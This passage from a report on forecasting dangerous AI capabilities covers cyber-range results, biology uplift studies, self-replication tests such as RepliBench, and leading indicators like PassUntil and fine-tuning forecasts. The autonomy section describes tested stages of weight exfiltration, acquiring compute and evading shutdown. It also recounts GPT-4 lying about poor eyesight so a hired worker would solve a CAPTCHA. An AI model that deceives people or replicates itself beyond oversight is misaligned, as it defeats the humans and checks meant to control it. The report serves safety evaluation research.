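Most of the table's rows compare the same few pairs of models. Five compare Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, and three compare Sol with GPT-6 Astra. If Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, as Epoch's analysis suggests, its five rows all reflect one unusual event. A forecaster who treated them as five separate cases would be far too confident that models soon succeed where their predecessors scored zero.

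The choice of tests also favours large jumps, because a test hard enough to challenge the newest model will usually leave its predecessors near zero. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it, and Cheng and colleagues welcomed ExploitBench and ExploitGym because they were hard enough. Opus 4.6's score of 0 out of 41 appeared in May, next to its successor's 21, so nobody could have been reassured by it before the successor existed. Likewise, AISI published Sol's failures at Zero Energy together with the Astra models' successes.

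The "Cooling Tower" result is a better test of the inference from one model to the next, because AISI published the zero first and the success later. "The Last Ones" was also unsolved before Mythos Preview. Irregular's hard tasks are an intermediate case, because the company had long known about the low scores but wrote about them after they had risen. If the scores had stayed near zero, it would have had less reason to publish.

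Developers have mixed incentives. A low score supports a decision to release a model, and a high one supports a claim to technical leadership or a decision to restrict access. Epoch AI notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. That is a reasonable objection to claims about immediate harm, but not to the improvement in scores, which AISI confirmed with its own tests. GPT-5.5's similar results are further evidence that the improvement was real.

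A fairer sample would include every model that attempted one fixed test, including those that failed. AISI's results on "The Last Ones" provide a small sample of this kind. Before Mythos Preview, AISI tested four Anthropic models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4), and none finished. For six of these eight models, the same developer's next tested model also failed to finish. In the other two cases, the next models were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both finished.

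That is two of the eight steps, or one in four, although AISI gave Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o only 10 million tokens, too few for any model to have finished. Leaving those two out makes it one in three. Some steps also skip models that AISI did not include. Even if all eight steps were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 3% to 65%. This cyber range is also in the sample partly because models solved it. On "Cooling Tower", the result stayed at zero from Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

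## What followed null results in biology and autonomy evaluations

In biology, the equivalent of a zero on a cyber range is usually a null result, meaning an uplift study that finds no statistically significant difference. A null result is weaker evidence of inability than repeated failures at Zero Energy, because most of these studies were too small to detect even a large effect.

### How much a null result can miss

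A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. It depends on the number of participants and on how often they succeed without help. The table shows roughly how many participants each group needs for 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Success rate without AI | People per group to detect a 1.5-fold rise | People per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
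| 5% | 1,470 | 430 |
| 10% | 680 | 200 |
| 20% | 290 | 80 |
| 40% | 95 | 20 |

Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet-only group finished. At that rate, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

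Pooling the results of all five tasks gives a more precise estimate. On a typical task, AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. Still, the upper end of the interval is more useful for a safety decision than the word "insignificant", because it shows that an effect much above 2.6-fold is unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025.

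### The two studies of January 2024

The policy research organisation RAND published one of the earliest null results. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks each to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Eight experts scored the plans on a 9-point scale. Plans made with AI averaged 3.30 and plans made without it 3.52, a difference that chance could easily have produced (p = 0.64). The team scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

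The chatbots still had their safeguards, and one refused many detailed questions. Differences between teams also affected scores more than access to AI did. Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios with a chatbot. Two had little experience of biology or AI and scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, made up of experienced AI users, scored 5.24, mainly by reading published research, although fewer experts judged its plan.

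Mouton and colleagues at RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' "capability frontier", but they did not measure how far beyond, and a forecast about the next model depends on that distance. The study covered only planning, so Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND may have overstated its results by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack.

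The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a 10-point scale, by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The experts may have gained more because of the model they used rather than their skill, since their version of GPT-4 did not refuse requests, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

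Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. The correction divides the 5% threshold by that number, so with 50 comparisons each p-value would have to be below 0.1%. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It warned against relying on significance here, because the usual methods guard against false alarms and a missed danger may do much more harm. It also acknowledged that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects.

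### Models overtake virologists on a written test

Fifteen months after these studies, OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical knowledge of laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test, gave virologists questions from their own specialties and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22%, and o3 scored 44%. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

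In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records predicted when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most expected it after 2030, but the institute found that o3 had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level.

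AI also helped novices on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9) and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. They still scored lower than the models did alone, so they did not make full use of the models' knowledge.

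In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, which it had done for earlier models. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The first of these safeguards came about 16 months after the null results, and neither company waited for proof of danger from an uplift study.

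Later models helped experts too. In a trial reported in Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The difference was significant, but the judges considered none of the plans fully viable.

### Weak effects in the laboratory

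Laboratory trials have shown much less. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. It found no significant difference between those with AI and those without, but if the two groups were equal in size, a significant result would have required at least four more people to succeed in one group than in the other.

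The much larger trial by Hong and colleagues surprised forecasters in the opposite direction from the written test. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results came out, what share of each group would finish the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, people with strong forecasting records | 8% | 16% |
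| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst forecasts, although there were only 17 of them. After learning the result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of people with AI would finish if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and that 11% would in 2030.

Those forecasts may be too low. One reading of the trial is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work, and that a chatbot cannot supply it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*) tested this reading against the participants' notebooks and conversations. They concentrated on a task whose first step, choosing materials, could be done entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 participants with AI had requested the right materials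 but only 12 had completed the task, so hands-on skill looked like the bottleneck.

But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). If the other 31 people who requested materials had also started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly might also have been worse in the laboratory.

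Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. The newer models also handled badly written questions better. The null result was therefore partly due to model faults that later generations have corrected. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on inexperience as a protection.

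### Why written tests and laboratory results diverge

Even a model that gives perfect answers can help only someone who asks the right questions. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Those who used AI more did not do better at the one task where the researchers could test this. The AI group's belief that it was helping fell between the second and eighth weeks.

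Some knowledge is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Test makers have tried to make their tests more like practical lab work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results.

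Deciding what to do next is another weakness. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents real laboratory records that stopped at a decision, and the agents had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed, so a knowledge test would have overestimated them. A small improvement in judgment, or a user who can supply the hint, could raise the score considerably. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and each agent tried each one once.

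AISI has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and the institute checked feasibility in a laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. This second finding is compatible with a null result, because it doesn't show how many would have succeeded without AI. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that by October 2026 models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

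Working scientists describe a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* summarises a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Laboratory trials also take so long that the next model often exists before anyone sees the result for the current one. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Participants had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and, in the final days, Opus 4.1. By publication, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so anyone who cited the trial as evidence about current models was already making a forecast from older ones.

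### Autonomy tests from GPT-4 to RepliBench

Autonomy evaluations test whether a model could copy itself to other computers, pay its own running costs and avoid being shut down. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested some of the skills this requires. It found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own, but the team had not fine-tuned the model for the task or tested the final version. The model did have limited success with one part of the work. With a researcher operating the browser, it persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

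Later that year, the same team published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which tested four simple agents on 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the others. The team wrote that these tests could not give good assurance about the next generation, such as a model with 100 times the effective training compute, unless developers also ran evaluations during training. In early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed every milestone of one of DeepMind's self-proliferation tasks.

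Two years after the GPT-4 assessment, results were more mixed. UK AISI built RepliBench, a benchmark for tracking early signs of self-replication. It divides the problem into obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of the developer's systems, setting up the copy on new computers, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested for the April 2025 paper. It had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 when given only the hardest versions.

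Ten attempts is a generous allowance, because a model that succeeds only about 7% of the time on each independent attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If the model had to complete four such stages in a row and every failure sent it back to the start, it would succeed about once in 50,000 tries. RepliBench's results are therefore compatible with both rapid progress on individual stages and almost no ability to complete the full sequence.

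Models acquired routine computing skills first. By April 2025, they could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread copies of themselves, and steal model weights protected by simple security. They had trouble passing banks' and cloud companies' identity checks and keeping copies running reliably for long periods.

Identity checks had been a barrier, but by December 2025 models were getting better at passing them and at obtaining computing power in controlled tests, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. The technology site Hyperight reports that two leading models succeeded 60% of the time on AISI's self-replication tests. AISI describes these tasks as simplified, so 60% is not the chance that a model would escape and survive in the real world. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends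 Report* says that AISI had found no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

Cyber and software tests from 2026 cover some of the skills needed for replication. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at Zero Energy in runs that typically lasted almost two days, which suggests that it could get past much stronger security than RepliBench's simple set-ups, at least without active defenders. But a replicating model would also have to earn money, maintain its copies and adapt for weeks or months while people tried to shut it down. It would need good judgment about open-ended problems, and METR found the models of 2026 still weak at this. The old failures are therefore a poor guide to what today's models can do, but the newer results don't show that any model can do the whole task.

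### The pace compared with cyber

Cyber scores changed most abruptly, but the jump at Zero Energy followed a climb that began with apprentice-level tasks in 2023. Models went from failing at replication that same year to succeeding at 60% of simplified tests less than three years later, which is not obviously slower. Scores on written virology tests also rose quickly. The clearest exception is novices' performance in the laboratory, where the best trial found no significant change.

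A common explanation is that models improve fastest at tasks a computer can check. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The same difference affects reinforcement learning, although a written virology test with an answer key can be graded as quickly as a capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenge.

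The explanation accounts for much of the pattern but not all of it. A computer can check many parts of a plasmid design, yet models still had trouble with the whole task in October 2026. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to improve programming and good reasons not to train models for dangerous biology. The two fields would probably have advanced at different speeds even if checking were equally easy. Uplift studies also measure the person using the model, and a novice still has to learn lab skills such as pipetting, even though a new model may know far more than its predecessor.

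Automatic checking also affects how soon anyone notices an improvement. AISI can run a new model on a cyber range within days, and GPT-6 Astra's median successful run at Zero Energy cost $429. Hong and colleagues scheduled almost 24,000 hours of participants' work for their trial. Evaluators cannot repeat that for every release, so they could miss a jump in laboratory uplift for several generations. Some of the apparent difference in pace may therefore be due to how often evaluators test new models.

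Repeating the trial with current models would help separate these explanations. The models now make fewer mistakes in the computer-based steps, while new participants would have no more laboratory skill than the old ones. If bad advice was the main obstacle in 2025, many more people with AI should finish the core tasks. If completion stayed near 5%, the case that hands-on skill is the real barrier would be much stronger. A repeat with 75 people per group could detect an increase to the 27% that forecasters had expected, but would probably miss a rise from 5% to 10%.

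## Signals that rise before the pass rate does

Repeating an uplift study with newer models reveals an improvement only after it has happened. To prepare for a model that does not exist yet, a developer needs a leading indicator, a measurement that rises far enough ahead of the pass rate to act on.

How early a signal must rise depends on how often new models are released. Claude Mythos Preview followed Claude Opus 4.6 by about two months, so a signal that first rose in Mythos Preview's tests would have come too late to warn about that model. The signal also has to track the dangerous task itself, because general measures of ability rise with almost every new model, even when a particular skill doesn't improve. For example, GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on most cyber tests but hardly better at evading detection.

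The rarer the jumps from zero to success, the larger the share of an indicator's alarms that are false. Suppose an indicator goes off before 80% of the generations with a jump and 20% of the generations without one. If one generation in four has a jump, 57% of the alarms are correct. If one in twenty has a jump, only 17% of the alarms are correct.

### Partial credit on Cybench

The most common indicators give credit for part of a task. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divides 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions into subtasks, each with its own question and answer. In one task, the agent has to get past a login page protected by one-time passwords. Its subtasks are to identify the file that contains the login details, the file that contains the flaw in the password check, the flaw itself and the kind of input that exploits it, and finally to submit the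 flag. The agent gets a few turns and one answer per question, and moves on to the next question even if its answer was wrong.

This produces three scores: the share of flags captured without the questions, the share captured with them, and the average share of subtasks solved.

| Model | Flags without guidance | Flags with guidance | Subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
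| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

The subtask scores are well above zero, but they rank the models differently from the pass rate. OpenAI's o1-preview solved the largest share of subtasks but captured only four flags without guidance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured seven. The three-task difference could be luck, or it could mean that answering specific questions is a different skill from working out which questions to ask.

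Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each task in the original competition, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. These times were a good predictor of which tasks the models could solve. Without guidance, the models between them solved 73% of the tasks that had taken people up to 11 minutes, and none that had taken longer. The subtask questions also act as hints, and with them GPT-4o solved a task that had taken people 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same hints, three attempts and a more flexible command line, solved one that had taken just over two hours. These comparisons are rough, since the human teams had no such hints and the competitions differed.

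By November 2025, the best score on Cybench had risen to 82%, or about 33 of the 40 tasks. The 2024 results had given reason to expect improvement, because models already had many of the skills they needed and could solve some longer tasks with hints. But those results did not show when scores would improve. Some of the rise may have come from looser test conditions, since Zhang and colleagues had allowed only 15 turns per unguided attempt and limited the input to 6,000 tokens.

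### Partial credit and the cyber jumps of 2026

Step counts on "The Last Ones" would have given some warning. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps but never finished. If all steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with that average would finish about one attempt in five. An evaluator who did this calculation would have expected even a slightly better model to finish, as Mythos Preview did.

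The average alone doesn't show whether the model kept stopping at the same step because it lacked one skill, or how much each step matters to an attacker. Exploring a network, for example, is usually easier and less harmful than taking it over.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) connects partial progress to danger by modeling an attack as a series of phases. The attack's probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each phase, given that all the earlier phases succeeded. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a phase, with probabilities a and b, the phase succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For example, if deceptive emails get an attacker into a network 30% of the time and a software weakness does so 20% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time. An indicator that tracks only one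 of these routes would miss part of the danger. Anterola and colleagues present their figures as illustrations, and they note that "The Last Ones" can't measure this first phase because it gives every model the same way in.

The crash ladder would have been less helpful than the step counts. Opus 4.6 had a single crash at tier 3, which gave no sign that its successor would reach tier 5 ten times. The older model's two working Firefox exploits were a better warning. ExploitBench appeared too late to provide any warning about Mythos Preview.

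Tasks of graded difficulty also have to be ranked correctly, and Irregular's predicted difficulty levels were only a rough guide. Ranking tasks by how long people take to solve them is more objective, but it only works for tasks that people have solved.

In biology, the monitored steps in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial similarly hinted at progress that did not show in the completion rate, though it is still unclear whether that progress reflected real uplift.

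### Counting very rare successes

Evaluators can also measure the rate of complete success precisely enough to distinguish one success in a thousand attempts from one in a hundred thousand. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this, PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The evaluator generates answers to a problem until one or two are correct, up to a limit of 100,000 answers, and divides the number of successes by the number of attempts.

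They trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models rose steadily with size on several tasks, roughly following

p = e^(−cN^(−a))

Here p is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and a are positive constants that vary by task. Two measured success rates are enough to fit the curve. Suppose one model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model twice its size succeeds once in 3,400. The natural logarithms of these rates are −11.5 and −8.1, so doubling the size multiplies the logarithm by 0.71. Multiplying by 0.71 again for each further doubling gives a forecast for larger models.

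| Relative size | Success rate | Source of the figure | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | measured | almost 100% |
| 2 | 0.03% | measured | 99.7% |
| 4 | 0.3% | forecast | 97% |
| 8 | 1.7% | forecast | 84% |
| 16 | 5.6% | forecast | 56% |
| 32 | 13% | forecast | 25% |

An evaluator who gave each model ten attempts would probably see nothing but zeros from the first three.

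Hu and colleagues used their models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast their largest model's pass rate on a set of programming problems. They fitted a separate curve to each problem because performance improves later on hard problems than on easy ones. They forecast 5.987% and measured 5.990%. Their forecast for a task of identifying films from emojis was 19% too high. These results are impressive, but the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one down, which is a short distance to extrapolate.

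On five of eight tasks involving unusual patterns, success rose faster in larger models than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes even in 100,000 attempts. Forecasts can also be too high. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step of a long task follows the formula, success on the whole task rises more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it.

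Cost is the main obstacle to using this method for dangerous capabilities. AISI's capture-the-flag attempts cost $10 each on average, and at that price 100,000 attempts at one task with one model would cost $1 million. The method is more practical for short tasks and individual milestones. It does not suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

### The probability of a known solution

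Calculating the probability that a model would write one particular correct solution takes much less compute, because it needs only a single pass through the model. Suppose the solution is an exploit of 200 tokens. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% would write the whole exploit about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 95% per token it would do so once in about 29,000 attempts, and at 98% once in 57. Going from 90% to 95% makes success about 50,000 times as likely, yet both models would almost certainly fail every attempt in an ordinary evaluation.

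This probability can be far below the true success rate, because other solutions may also work. If a thousand exploits were each as likely as the known one, the model at 95% per token would succeed about 3.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators can't calculate a success rate from the known solution alone. They supplemented measured success rates with the loss on the correct answer. On easier problems they could measure both, and they applied the relationship between the two to problems too hard to produce enough successes.

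The comparison is even harder for a long cyberattack, because the model responds to the output of each command and may take a different route from the expert who wrote the reference solution. A rising probability for the reference solution would be a useful warning, but a low one would be weak evidence that the model can't carry out the attack.

### Bringing an ability forward with fine-tuning

Both of those methods work best when the model has at least a trace of the ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) started with models that scored no better than chance and tried to predict when later ones would improve. They fine-tuned these models on the task with different amounts of data. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data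 moved that point earlier still.

They described the shift with the formula

E(D) = k(log D)^a + C

where E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are constants. After fitting the formula to the fine-tuned models, they reduced D to the handful of examples that a prompt contains. The result is a forecast of the loss at which an ordinary model will begin to succeed.

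Snell and colleagues fitted their formula to models with 3 billion parameters, and its forecasts for models with 7 and 13 billion were close on all four benchmarks. They then repeated the forecasts with progressively weaker models to see how much warning the method could give. On a broad test of knowledge and a set of mathematical word problems, the method worked with models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability first appeared. On the other two benchmarks, which tested common sense and grammar, it needed models trained with about half.

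Snell and colleagues also forecast how large Meta's Llama 2 models would have to be to solve problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded 0.16% of the time. The paper predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this, because no Llama 2 model is that large.

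A fourfold increase in compute may be less than one generation's progress, especially since better algorithms can have the same effect as more compute. The forecasts also use pretraining loss to measure how advanced a model is. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, so the forecasts could have missed the large difference between them.

To fine-tune a model on a dangerous capability, evaluators need good examples of the harmful task, and the training creates a more dangerous model that they then have to protect. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Even so, a model that starts to succeed after a little fine-tuning is a clear warning, whether or not the formula gives an accurate date for the next model.

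### Forecasting from other models and tests

Forecasters can use existing models instead of training new ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark scores for 77 open models from 21 families. Three underlying measures explained about 97% of the variation in scores. One was general ability, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these measures to success on a harder task.

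To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict the results of stronger ones. They could often forecast when models would go from near-chance to high scores on tasks that other researchers had called emergent. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks using models that scored much lower. Programming ability was especially important for agents, which suggests that ordinary programming benchmarks may give early warning of some cyber abilities.

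Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 models, most of them released in the meantime. The curves for the emergent tasks still gave accurate predictions. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could adjust the curves after seeing the results.

The method still needs some models that score slightly above chance on the hard task. If every model scores exactly zero, many different curves fit equally well, and the forecaster can't tell where the rise begins. Berti and colleagues describe a related approach that looks for simpler tasks on which success correlates with later success on the hard task. With this approach, emergent abilities were harder to predict than other abilities, but not impossible.

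*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts benchmark scores by date. It compares six forecasting methods on past data from 38 models. The method chosen for the final forecasts uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. Another method was slightly more accurate on the past data, with a typical error of 8 percentage points instead of 10, but it required benchmark results that many leading models lacked.

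Cybench scores were forecast to reach 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best scaffolds in January 2026, with the best scaffolds rising to 90% in December 2026. The actual best score was already 82% in November 2025. A curve through the two forecasts for the best scaffolds reaches 82% around July 2026, so progress was about eight months ahead of the forecast. The forecast was uncertain from the start, with a 95% confidence interval for reaching 90% that ran from April 2026 to April 2029.

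Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they had fitted them mostly to models that predate the first reasoning models. One benchmark can't show that the method usually predicts progress too late. An eight-month error is still small compared with the error of assuming, from the 2024 results, that tasks above 11 minutes would remain out of reach.

Like forecasts from time horizons, these forecasts predict averages. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work by Owen, who could predict the average score on a large collection of tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. For example, a forecast of 66% on Cybench does not identify which 14 of the 40 tasks will remain unsolved.

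### Warnings during a training run

These forecasts all compare one model with another, but a developer might also get a warning while a single model is still in training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed. All of them learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, and most of the improvement came suddenly, at a point that ranged from 5,650 to 7,400 training steps.

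Before a model can do this, one of its components has to learn to attend to the previous token. Howe used the time this component appeared in each run to predict when the ability would follow. The two times had a rank correlation of 0.977, and the typical warning came 975 steps ahead, about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning. It was useless as a leading indicator because it detected the change as it was happening.

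To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability, either because their data contained no repeated sequences or because they had too few layers. The indicator did not trigger in any of these runs. Howe then designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the indicator gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. When Howe required an early improvement in behaviour as well as the internal component, the false alarms disappeared and the warning time doubled to 1,900 steps.

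The improved indicator gave no false alarms in 33 such runs, which leaves false-alarm rates of up to 8.7% plausible. The timing rule was less robust. It assumed a fixed delay of 975 steps between the alarm and the ability's appearance, which worked on two new set-ups, but halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that the ability appears at about 1.19 times the alarm's step count. This rule succeeded in all five runs of a further test.

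Howe's experiments tested a single simple ability in two-layer models trained on one consumer graphics card. Nobody knows of a comparable internal component for planning a cyberattack or designing a virus. Frontier developers also can't train dozens of copies of their largest model to measure false alarms. Howe acknowledges both problems. Other developers could still adopt the testing method now, since few proposed indicators come with a measured warning time and false-alarm rate.

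### When the warning is late or never comes

Forecasts based on pretraining loss are often unreliable even for ordinary benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the rest were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose suddenly. Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one study and went up and down in another, although both studies used some of the same training data.

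Lourie and colleagues describe the problem as unreliability "under current practice", and better methods may reduce it. One task that appeared to have no trend showed a clearer trend when the models covered a wider range of losses. A forecast that is wrong by a few months can still be useful as a warning, but a forecaster who expects a smooth curve will get no warning from a task on which scores rise suddenly.

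The deeper objection is that warning signs may not appear early enough to measure. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind forecasts based on precursors, the milder abilities that evaluators expect to see first. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability and appear early enough for a test to catch it. Evaluators must also track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms as well as compute, and have a record of accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities predictably come first, such as basic programming before writing complicated code with a hidden back door, but they argue that nobody can yet justify these assumptions rigorously.

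Suppose a precursor appears L months before the dangerous ability, evaluators test every T months, and new safeguards take R months to prepare. A warning is certain to come in time only if L is at least T + R. With tests every two months and one month to prepare, the precursor has to appear at least three months ahead. If it appears only two months ahead, evaluators have an even chance of catching it in time.

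Developers can improve those odds by testing checkpoints during training, which shortens T, and by preparing safeguards before they need them, which shortens R. Neither step helps if the precursor and the dangerous ability appear at the same time. In their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart suggest this could happen if one underlying improvement produced both. Better elicitation could also raise both scores at once, without any new training.

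A leading indicator can still be useful even if it isn't guaranteed to work. Opus 4.6's step count and rare exploits were good reasons to expect more from its successor, even if not every jump has such a precursor. A flat indicator is much weaker evidence than a rising one, because evaluators would also see a flat one if they had chosen the wrong precursor. Ruan and colleagues' published curves and Pimpale and colleagues' dated forecasts have begun to supply the record of forecasts that Barnett and Thiergart found missing, although neither covers a catastrophic ability.

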